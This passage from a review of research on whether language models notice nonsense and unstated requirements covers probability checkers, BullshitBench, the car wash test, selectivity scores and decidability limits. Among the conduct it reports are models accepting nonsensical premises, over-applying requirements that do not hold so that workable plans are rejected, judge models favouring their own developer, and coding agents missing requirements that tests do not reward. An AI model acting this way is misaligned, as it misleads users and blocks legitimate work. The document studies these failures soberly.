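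Larger models did not solve the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 20 points during training. Accuracy on pairs like "guest" and "medication" never rose above chance, and the larger models seemed to get worse. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally improved with training, and the largest models did best.

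The likely reason is that models use the topic of a sentence to predict its next word, and medical text mentions medication far more often than guests. Suppose, for illustration, that being on topic makes a word 100 times more probable and being impossible makes it 20 times less probable. If "guest" has a relative probability of 1, "patient" has 100, "medication" has 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and "stamp" has 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. This model has learned that medications don't discover things, since it ranks "patient" far above "medication" and "guest" far above "stamp". It still ranks "medication" above "guest" because the topic has a larger effect than the impossibility.

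A statistical analysis supports this account. After adjusting for how typical and how common the words were, the models were more accurate when the possible word was more closely related to its sentence, and less accurate when the impossible word was. Relatedness has a similar effect on people's expectations. Michaelov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people read about a visit to an art museum and "waiting in a long…". Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" can follow, but readers' minds were better prepared for "painting". People can still reject both words when they stop to think.

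Relatedness may also explain part of the success that Hu and colleagues reported. Their endings tend to become less related to the topic as they make less sense. For example, ice, snow and fire all relate to temperature, but "yesterday" doesn't. Their analysis adjusts for how common an ending is, but not for how closely it relates to the opening. Relatedness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models that Michaelov and colleagues tested did much better when both words were off topic.

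This is a serious weakness in a checker based on probability. Any threshold low enough to accept "guest" would also accept "medication". A program with a single signature, which allows only living things to discover cures, would sort all five endings correctly. Because language models tend to stay on topic, their nonsense is more likely to resemble "medication" than "stamp". Both studies measured the probabilities assigned by models trained to predict text, not a chatbot's answers. A model could rank two sentences wrongly and still answer correctly when asked which makes sense.

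### Choosing the sentence that makes sense

Some early tests of judgement also relied on probabilities, because the models of the time could not answer questions in words. Wang and colleagues asked in 2019 which of two similar statements makes sense, such as the ones about putting a turkey or an elephant in the fridge. For a statement with *n* words, they used the score

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

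where *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i* given all the other words. A statement with predictable words gets a low score, and the program chose the statement with the lower one.

The benchmark has 2,021 pairs. BERT, a model from 2018, chose correctly 70.1% of the time, and ELMo, an older type of model, 69.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. People scored 99.1%, but that figure is inflated because at least three people tried each pair, and the researchers rewrote or removed any pair that more than half of them got wrong.

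In a second task, the models had to choose which of three reasons explained why the bad statement makes no sense. The writers deliberately put words from the statement into the wrong reasons, such as "an elephant cannot eat a fridge". ELMo got 33.4% right, about the same as guessing, and BERT got 45.6%. People scored over 97%. So a model could often identify the bad statement without any sign that it had the right reason.

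In one pair, one statement puts New York in the north-eastern part of the USA, and the other puts the USA in the north-eastern part of New York. Both contain the same words, so relatedness to the topic doesn't help, and ELMo chose the wrong one. After further training on text that included "New York is a city" and "the USA is a country", ELMo chose the right statement but still picked the wrong reason. These models are long obsolete, and the benchmark is now interesting mainly because it tested the verdict and the reason separately.

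### "Apple cake" and "cake apple"

Later models can answer in words. *The Two Word Test* (Riccardi and Desai, 2023) asked three of them to judge whether pairs of nouns make sense. English speakers understand "beach ball", but "ball beach" has no common meaning. Both are a noun followed by a noun, so grammar doesn't explain the difference. To tell them apart, a model needs some information about what the words stand for and how people combine them.

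The human judgements came from *Noun–noun combination*, in which Graves, Binder and Seidenberg (2012) collected ratings for 2,160 pairs. They made the meaningless pairs by reversing meaningful ones, and 150 people rated pairs from 0 ("makes no sense") to 4 ("makes complete sense"). The instructions gave "goat sky" as an example of a 0, "fox mask" of a 2 and "computer programmer" of a 4. Riccardi and Desai removed 392 pairs with average ratings near the middle, which left 1,768.

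Riccardi and Desai tested the April 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. People's average ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, but the models gave most pairs a 2 or a 3. The researchers counted a rating as a failure if there was less than a 5% chance that a human rater would have given it. GPT-4 failed on 23.4% of the pairs, Bard on 42.7% and GPT-3.5 on 49.3%. On the 868 pairs on which people agreed most, GPT-4's failure rate was nearly the same, but the other two models' rates rose to about 60%.

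Models of that time often had difficulty with numbers, so the scale itself could have caused some of the failures. Riccardi and Desai therefore repeated the test with only two possible answers, "makes sense" and "nonsense". They report how well each model separated the two kinds of pair and which answer it favoured. Together, these measures imply the following error rates for all 1,768 pairs:

| Model | Nonsense accepted | Sensible pairs rejected |
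|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 13% | 25% |
| **Bard** | 57% | 23% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 75% | 7% |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every pair. Riccardi and Desai describe Bard as the model that tended to reject sensible pairs, but GPT-4 rejected about as many, and Bard also accepted more than half of the nonsense pairs. GPT-4 did much better overall than the other two, and its error rates fell to about 7% and 13% on the 868 clearest pairs.

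The final version of the study, which included newer models, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in September 2024, according to the University of South Carolina (2024), where both researchers work. In an article that the Sun Journal republished, Desai writes that the models did badly mainly because they rated the pairs as too meaningful. They rated "cake apple" between 2 and 4, while people rated it about 1. The models did better when the task was changed to a yes-or-no question, but even the best, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were still well below human performance.

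Desai accepts that "ball beach" could describe a beach covered with balls. The models might therefore have rated whether anyone could give the pair a meaning, rather than whether it already has one. The test has no objectively right answers, so it measures only agreement with human raters. Desai argues that the human standard is the useful one for systems that act on people's behalf. If the details of an insurance claim make no sense, he wants the system to reply that they seem to belong to a different claim, rather than interpret them creatively and refuse payment. The models in the study are now several generations old, so its error rates are poor estimates for current models.

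### Questions that have no sensible answer

BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, comes closer to ordinary use by testing whether a model objects to a nonsensical question. The current version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to the benchmark's page on Arena, a site that compares AI models, every question uses real terminology in a form that looks legitimate.

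The website AI Productivity gives the example of a finance question about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards. The question is grammatical and none of its predicates clearly applies to the wrong kind of thing, but it wrongly presupposes that fonts and colours cause measurable changes in earnings. Gostev used 13 techniques to write such questions. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* mentions three: the "plausible nonexistent framework", the "misapplied mechanism" and the "specificity trap".

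Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade each reply separately:

- **Green (2 points):** the reply clearly identifies the question as incoherent.
- **Amber (1 point):** it points out some problems but still works within the question's premise.
- **Red (0 points):** it answers as if the question made sense.

The final score is the average of the three grades. The headline figure is the share of questions that received clear objections. Arena reports that this share ranges from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table gives one model from each of seven developers.

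| Developer | Model | Clear objections |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| **Alibaba** | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| **xAI** | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| **Google** | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| **DeepSeek** | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| **Mistral** | Mistral Large | 2% |

These scores cover models up to GPT-5.4, and the leading developers have released newer models since, so the table shows how far apart models were at one time, not a current ranking. Scores can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly objected to 43% of the questions, while later Claude models clearly objected to between 74% and 91%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time.

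Larger models tended to score higher, but size explains only part of the variation. DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 and scored far lower. Extra reasoning before the reply did not reliably raise scores, and in several model families it lowered them. Arena suggests that developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so a model uses the extra time to construct an answer instead of examining the question. It concludes that developers can train models to object to nonsense, and that this behavior doesn't appear automatically as models get larger or reason for longer.

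### Does a clear objection measure detection?

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 published replies, argues that the benchmark mixes up whether a model notices nonsense with whether it refuses to go along with it. The judges' instructions give 0 points to a reply that treats the nonsensical terms as a metaphor and then answers. One question about company law included the made-up term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply 0.

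To find out how common this is, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 red replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in about 6% of the replies. Adding words such as "metaphor" to the search raised the figure to about 25%, but these words were more common in red replies than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model detected anything.

The critique also recalculates the scores with the 6% moved from red to amber. On the scale from 0 to 2, Anthropic's average rises from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, which leaves the gap at about 0.58. With the wider search, the gap narrows to 0.52. The objection is correct about what the benchmark measures, but on the critique's own figures it explains little of the difference between these two developers. No study of replies alone, including a text search, can count the cases where a model noticed the nonsense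 but didn't mention it.

Reply length may also bias the judges. They consider whether a reply's answer outweighs its objection, so a long reply can lose points even if its objection would have been enough in a short one. Ashita Orbis compared 25 models with less and more reasoning. More reasoning helped 8 of them, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. It shortened Claude models' replies by an average of 47 characters and lengthened other models' replies by 155. Models whose replies grew tended to lose points, though the correlation was modest (−0.38).

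One of the critique's examples can be read in more than one way. Without extra reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its reply to a legal question by saying that the supposed effect was zero, and scored 2. With extra reasoning, it called the question "magnificent", combined several theories into an answer and scored 0. Ashita Orbis takes the second reply as a sign of deeper understanding, but the extra reasoning could just as well have led the model to accept the question's premise.

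Models used as judges may favor their own developer's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is both a judge and the leading contestant, graded Anthropic's models slightly more strictly than the other two judges did, but GPT-5.2 was more generous than the others to OpenAI's models, by 0.26 points. The three judges disagreed about 30% of the replies, and by a standard measure their agreement fell just short of the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. These figures also need some caution because Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* describes the analysis as an afternoon's work with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic.

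The benchmark has a good defence, which the critique accepts. If someone asks about an invented medical concept and gets a treatment plan, it makes no difference to them whether the model noticed that the concept was invented. Likewise, it makes no difference whether a checker detects nonsense if it still returns "accept".

All 100 questions are nonsense, which is a more serious limitation for anyone choosing a checker. The benchmark measures only false acceptances, so a model that objected to every question would score 100%. To measure false rejections, a developer would need to add sensible questions that look equally strange, such as ones about a real but obscure legal doctrine or an unusual combination of medicines that doctors do prescribe.

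### When models accept too much or reject too much

The format of the question explains some of these errors. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models in the noun-pair study gave most pairs a middle score, which made nonsense look more meaningful than it was. When GPT-4 had to choose between two answers, it erred in the other direction, rejecting sensible pairs at a higher rate than it accepted nonsense ones. The wording of the question may also matter. In the experiment on odd sentences in context, two small models gave isolated sentences much lower scores than people did.

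An open question makes false acceptance more likely, because the model has to object without being asked to. Someone who asks how fonts affect earnings hasn't asked whether the question makes sense. A developer who uses the same model as a checker would ask that directly. BullshitBench may therefore underestimate how well a model would do as a checker, but its results don't show by how much.

Format cannot explain most of the variation between models, though. Given the same noun pairs and the same two answer choices, GPT-3.5 accepted 75% of the nonsense and GPT-4 accepted 13%. Given the same 100 questions, some models objected almost every time and others almost never. A model's training seems to matter more than the wording of the question.

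Language models tend to accept nonsense when its words belong to the same subject and only the relation between them is wrong, as with a medication that discovers a cure or a font that changes a company's earnings. They are more likely to reject sensible text when it is unusual, especially without its context. A checker based on probability makes both mistakes because it ranks nonsense like the medication example above sensible but unusual text.

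In a system that rarely produces nonsense, false rejections would be a larger problem than missed nonsense. A checker with GPT-4's error rates on noun pairs would block about a quarter of that system's sensible outputs. Newer models may do much better, but a high score on a test made up entirely of nonsense cannot show that they reject fewer sensible outputs.

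## Do models notice requirements that nobody states?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, but the user should drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

The car's presence is an unstated requirement, a condition that an answer must meet although nobody mentions it. "Walk" is grammatical, contains no contradiction and describes something people do every day, so a check for nonsense would pass it. It is a bad answer only because it defeats the purpose of the trip. A developer can't list every such requirement, just as nobody can list every exception to a rule about driving, so the model has to work out which requirements matter.

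### The car wash test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question through Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten further attempts, only five models did so every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were.

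Some of the right answers had bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic car wash might require driving the car in, but chose "walk".

The data company Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven models had a higher success rate over ten attempts each, but the figures are only loosely comparable, because the human figure is the share of people who were right once, while a model's figure is the share of its own attempts that were right. Someone who has realised that the car must be there would probably give the same answer all ten times.

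The wording is also open to dispute, because it doesn't say where the car is or whether the user means to wash it on this trip. Walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash, or if the user wanted to look at the queue first. Some people who chose "walk" may have had such a reason, although many probably just answered too fast. Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since Wunderlich recommends giving models extra context and the company sells software for that. Opper has published the data, so others can check the counts, but a single question can't show how common such mistakes are.

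### Right answers that come from caution

A model that recommends driving may have taken account of where the car has to be. It may also favour driving, or whichever option seems more cautious, whatever the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these explanations by asking a second question to which the requirement doesn't apply. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. The two answers together are more informative than either one alone:

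| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | What the pair of answers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive** | Walk | The model takes the requirement into account |
| **Drive** | Drive | The model applies the requirement where it doesn't hold |
| **Walk** | Walk | The model misses the requirement |
| **Walk** | Drive | The model has the two cases reversed |

If a test's only question is about washing the car, both models that answer "drive" get full marks, although one of them would have answered "drive" whatever the trip was for.

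Li and colleagues measure the difference with a score called selectivity. Let *p*₁ be how often a model chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and *p*₀ how often it chooses that action when the requirement doesn't apply. Then

selectivity = *p*₁ − *p*₀

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action 100% of the time when the requirement applied and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always chose the constrained action would also have a perfect *p*₁, but its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a model that always took the shortcut (0 − 0 = 0).

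Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 100% of the cases where the requirement applied and 82% of those where it didn't, an average of 91%. An ordinary test, which includes only cases where the requirement applies, would have overstated the model's accuracy by 9 percentage points.

### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues first looked closely at seven open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. This let them compute exact probabilities for the two answers instead of counting replies. Their score for each question was

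*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The score was calculated for car washes at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, then for coffee shops at the same distances.

For coffee, *s* should be positive at short distances and negative at long ones. For washing a car, it should be negative at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. None of the models behaved this way. Their car wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee scores did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The requirement worked as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. Qwen3-32B, for example, preferred walking at every tested distance up to 3 kilometres for coffee and up to 1 kilometre for the car wash. Questions about filling a car's tank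 and replacing a flat tyre gave similar results.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving when the car wash was 100 metres away, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as probable as driving, while the other models scored between 4.6 and 26.7. For a car wash at that distance, its score was 3.0 lower, at −2.1, which makes driving about 8 times as probable as walking. Most of the other models would still have preferred walking after a similar reduction. GPT-OSS-120B also chose to drive in only one of Wunderlich's ten attempts, so its success depends on how someone asks the question.

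These scores describe the answer a model would give before writing out any reasoning. They may therefore underestimate models that normally reason first.

### One hundred pairs of questions

For models that return only text, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions are nearly identical. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with a light one. Five people judged each version without seeing its counterpart, and at least four had to prefer the same action. Two more people compared the versions and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized each batch of pairs before testing any model on it.

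The set excludes 41 of the 141 candidates. The car wash question seems to be one of them, because its identifier in the researchers' earlier collection is on the list of scenarios that failed validation even after a rewrite. This somewhat supports the complaint about its wording.

In July 2026 the researchers asked ten models to choose between the two actions, seven times for each version. The table shows the results for six of the models and for the people who validated the pairs.

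| | Constrained action when the requirement applies | Constrained action when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| **Human raters** | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

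All ten models more often applied a requirement that didn't hold than missed one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the questions where the requirement applied but ranked fourth in selectivity.

The human figure of 0.867 is too high to be a fair standard, because the same ratings were used to calculate it and to choose which pairs to keep. This left out the scenarios on which the raters disagreed, so a new group of people would probably score lower. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human figure, but the margins of error of the four best models all include it. The other six models were clearly below it, though a fairer human figure would narrow the gap.

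Choosing the cautious action often does little harm. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash without the car wastes the trip. But an overly cautious checker rejects plans that would work. If a checker judged plans the way GPT-5.4 chose between actions, it would accept about 8% of the plans that can't work and reject about 31% of the shortcuts that can.

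### Things that have to be there

Most of the requirements that the models failed to notice were of one kind. Li and colleagues sorted their scenarios into five groups. In the first, an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. The other four concern a method that can't do the job, a precondition that doesn't hold, a service that a business doesn't offer, and a step or opening time that the user has overlooked.

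When an object had to be present, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other groups. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time an object had to be present, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. This group has only 16 pairs, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. But 14 models showed a similar gap on their earlier collection, averaging 61.5% when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% on the rest.

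*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also found that models have difficulty with this kind of question. The benchmark has 100 questions of 20 types, including whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and whether to search the web for help with a broken internet connection. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on the questions about an object that has to be present, which tied for the lowest average of any type. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning had the best overall score, 80.3%. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test this. The benchmark also has no matching questions for which the obvious answer is right.

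Tang's finer comparisons are weak too. Extra reasoning seemed to raise GPT-5.4's score on questions about presence by 13.3 percentage points and lower Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Tang reports asking every question ten times, but the published totals match asking each one three times. With five questions of each type, each model would have given only 15 answers per type, so a difference of 6.7 points is a single answer.

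### A judge that knows the requirement

Describing an unstated requirement in a model's instructions can make it worse at checking answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from the experiment in two ways. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the reply being graded, it graded all 480 correctly. The researchers then gave it instructions that described the requirement for each pair, whichever version of the question it was grading. It still graded the answers correctly when the requirement applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong when the requirement didn't apply.

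A checker given a list of requirements that users tend to forget may apply them where they don't hold. For example, a checker told that a drive-through requires a vehicle may reject a good plan to meet a friend outside the drive-through. The list would also have to include the conditions under which each requirement applies, and working those out is the hard part.

### Impossible tasks full of numbers

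In the car wash question, the distance draws attention away from the purpose of the trip. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this salience bias in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* and tested it with 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. One user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel with an open bottom, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. Another wants to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over. Each request contains about six numbers that could draw the model into a calculation.

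A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and 8 of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. The models did worse on requests with more numbers. These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests and selected ones that strong models had failed.

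The scoring is also strict. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem early in 44% of its replies but continued with the task, which counts as a failure. Some of these replies may have been useful. For example, a model could point out that sand would run out of the funnel and add that a bucket of the same capacity would take 38 trips. Most users would be satisfied with that reply, but a judge could fail it for completing the calculation.

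Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had recognised a problem and gone ahead anyway, then asked those models about the relevant fact alone. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose cases in which the models had already shown they knew the fact. It also provides little evidence about the replies that never mentioned a problem, which made up more than half of the total for five of the models.

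In programming, too, AI agents can recognise a requirement without acting on it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests that this may happen because the tests used to reward them in training don't cover the requirement.

### Do better prompts help?

The simplest remedy is to have the model think about the goal first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a car wash 100 metres away, running each prompt 20 times. Without extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it recommended driving 85% of the time. When the prompt instead said that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, it did so only 30% of the time. With both additions and further background, it recommended driving every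 time.

Success seems to have depended on the step in which the model described the task. In all 17 successful attempts with the four-part prompt, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car needs to be moved, driving is the natural answer.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the four-part instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in 100 out of 100 attempts. When they were part of a 60-line prompt for a job interview coaching program, it answered correctly in 0% or 30% of attempts, depending on the user profile in the prompt. Jo argues that the model answered before reasoning because the longer prompt also told it to lead with specifics. One reply first recommended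 walking, then explained that the car had to be there. The study did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the instructions, so the model might have done just as well without them.

Wu and colleagues got large improvements from a different prompt, which told the model to check that the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible. But all their requests were impossible, and Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer. Prompts that only made the models more likely to reject any request, or to recommend driving, could have produced the same gains.

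Li and colleagues checked for this by trying several prompts on both versions of their 100 pairs. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones. In the last column, an increase means more mistakes.

| Instruction | Model | Correct when the requirement applies | Wrong when it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Set out situation, task, action and result** (Jo) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From 0% to 85% | Not tested |
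| **Check that the task is possible** (Wu and colleagues) | GLM-5.1 | From 26% to 57% | Not tested |
| **List the necessary conditions** (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Up 0.4 points | Up 4.9 points |
| **Break the goal into steps or resources** (Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek R1 | Up 3.3 points | Down 0.9 points |
| **Imagine that the main resource is missing** (Li and colleagues) | DeepSeek R1 | Down 0.3 points | Up 30.8 points |

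The main test covered four models and three prompts: to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations, only the last prompt on DeepSeek R1 gave a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, and it was small, at 0.041. Asking the same model to imagine that the main resource was missing reduced its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because it began to treat the requirement as if it always applied.

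One of these prompts had looked much better on the researchers' earlier collection of questions. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of questions it answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8% overall, but lowered it from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where a requirement applied, which were the ones the prompt was meant to help with.

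These results do not show that Jo's prompt fails. Li and colleagues did not test that exact prompt, and they did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all. Their four models also already answered most questions correctly when the requirement applied, which left little room for improvement. The prompt that helped DeepSeek R1 resembles Jo's in making the model describe the goal before it answers. But no prompt in these studies has produced a large gain that also holds up when the requirement is absent.

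Stating the requirement outright helped the weaker models. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length. This only works for users who have already thought of the requirement, and they have little need for the model's advice.

### Is the failure disappearing?

The famous question is now a poor test because developers may have trained later models on it or on the many discussions of it. Such training can't easily explain the early successes, though. Li and colleagues date the original post to 15 February 2026 and Wunderlich's test to 19 February, so the models that passed had almost certainly finished training before the question became famous. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of them, and in July it also correctly answered every question in the 100 pairs where an object had to be present. At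 least some models have therefore learned something more general than the answer to one question.

Other models still had this problem. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the requirements of presence in July, and every model in that experiment sometimes applied a requirement that didn't hold. None of these studies tested a model released after the first half of 2026, so they don't show whether newer models still fail. If a newer model answers "drive", it may only have learned the famous answer. A developer can check by asking about a boat that needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and then about a visit to the same dock to pay the bill.

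## Is there a limit in principle to automatic checking?

Experiments show how often particular models and checkers fail, but later models and checkers may do better. A few mathematical results apply to every program, including future ones. People often quote these results without their assumptions, which determine whether the results matter to anyone building a checker.

### Can a program always tell whether a statement could be true?

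In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can carry out a consistency check correctly on every formula of first-order logic, the standard notation for statements containing "every" and "some". One proof starts with the simpler task of predicting whether a program will ever stop:

1. Suppose a program *H* can tell whether any given program eventually stops on any given input.
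2. Use *H* to write another program, *D*. It receives the text of a program and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If *H* returns "yes", *D* runs forever. If *H* returns "no", *D* stops.
3. Run *D* on its own text. If *H* returns "yes", *D* runs forever, so *H* was wrong. If *H* returns "no", *D* stops, so *H* was wrong again. Therefore *H* cannot exist.
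4. A first-order formula can describe each step of a program's run and add that the program never stops. This formula can be true if and only if the program really runs forever. A program that could judge every formula would therefore do the job of *H*, which is impossible.

The same limit applies to deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises, because that also requires a consistency check. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists this problem among those on which every language model must sometimes fail.

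A program that tries every possible proof will eventually derive a contradiction from any formula that cannot be true, but it may search forever if the formula can be true. A checker that applied the first rule of the Tractarian filter, which requires truth in some possible world, would therefore never reach a verdict on some sensible sentences. The theorem excludes only a single program that judges every formula. It does not identify any formula that no program can judge, and it does not exclude a checker that gives up after a minute and returns "undecided", since such a checker makes no mistake.

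Developers can also choose a more limited language, in which a program can always decide.

| Language | What it can express | Can a program always decide? | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Propositional logic** | Fixed statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Yes | No known method avoids exponential growth |
| **Presburger arithmetic** | Addition and comparison of whole numbers, with "every" and "some" | Yes | At least doubly exponential growth |
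| **First-order logic** | Any predicates, with "every" and "some" | No | The program may never finish |

With 40 propositional statements, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations of true and false, and each further statement doubles the number. Doubly exponential growth is much faster. The hardest formulas of length *n* in Presburger arithmetic take at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps to check, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1, going from 5 symbols to 6 would raise the minimum from about 4 billion steps to about 18 billion billion. Many formulas that arise in practice, such as claims about meeting times, are much easier to check.

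In a narrow domain, a limited language may be all the developer needs. A railway has a finite number of trains and stations, so a ticketing program can replace "every train" in a rule with a list of the trains, which turns the rule into propositional logic. But a small extension to a language can make it impossible for any program to decide every statement, as adding multiplication to Presburger arithmetic does.

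### Can a checker learn from correct examples alone?

When nobody can write down rules for what is true, a developer may train a checker on examples instead. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether such a checker can learn to detect hallucinations, the usual name for false statements that a model presents as fact. They describe the task as a game between a detector and an opponent:

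- The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it.
- The opponent secretly picks one world as the real one. The opponent also picks a set *G*, which contains everything the language model under test might write.
- At each step, the detector receives one true statement. Every true statement appears sooner or later, in any order and possibly more than once.
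- The detector can test whether a particular statement belongs to a particular world or to *G*. It then guesses whether *G* contains anything false.

The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards. It has unlimited computing power, but nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

A small example shows how it can fail. Let statement *n* be "the machine ran for at least *n* days". In world 3 the machine broke down after three days, so only statements 1, 2 and 3 are true. There is one such world for every whole number, and one more in which the machine never breaks down and every statement is true. The model under test asserts all the statements, so it is right only in that last world. The opponent plays as follows:

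1. Repeat statement 1. This is exactly what the detector would see in world 1, where the model is wrong, so a successful detector must eventually report an error.
2. When it does, start repeating statement 2. The detector now sees what it would see in world 2, where the model is also wrong, so it must report an error again.
3. Continue with statement 3, statement 4 and so on.

Every statement eventually appears, so the real world is the one in which the machine never breaks down, and the model has made no errors. Yet the detector has reported errors infinitely often, because if it had ever stopped, it would have failed in one of the other worlds.

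Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of worlds if and only if a program can identify the real world on that list from true statements. One half of the proof is simple, because a program that has identified the real world can go through the possible statements one by one and look for any that the model asserts but that world excludes.

The other half uses a detector to identify the world. At each step, the program discards any world that lacks a statement it has received. It then runs the detector on each remaining world as if that world were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any world that contains a false statement. The real world passes both tests, and the program picks the lowest-numbered world remaining.

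E. Mark Gold introduced the identification problem in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares his setting to a child who hears mostly correct sentences, and calls his results "drastically negative". In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when every world has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world within it fully contains. The world in which the machine never breaks down has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its statements has a highest number *n*, and world *n* contains them all.

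Some infinite lists do satisfy the condition. Suppose world *i* consists of the multiples of *i*. The number *i* is a tell-tale, because any world that contains *i* also contains all multiples of *i*. A program can identify the world from the smallest number it has seen so far. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly present this list as one that no detector can handle, but the error does not affect their theorem.

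### What labelled errors add

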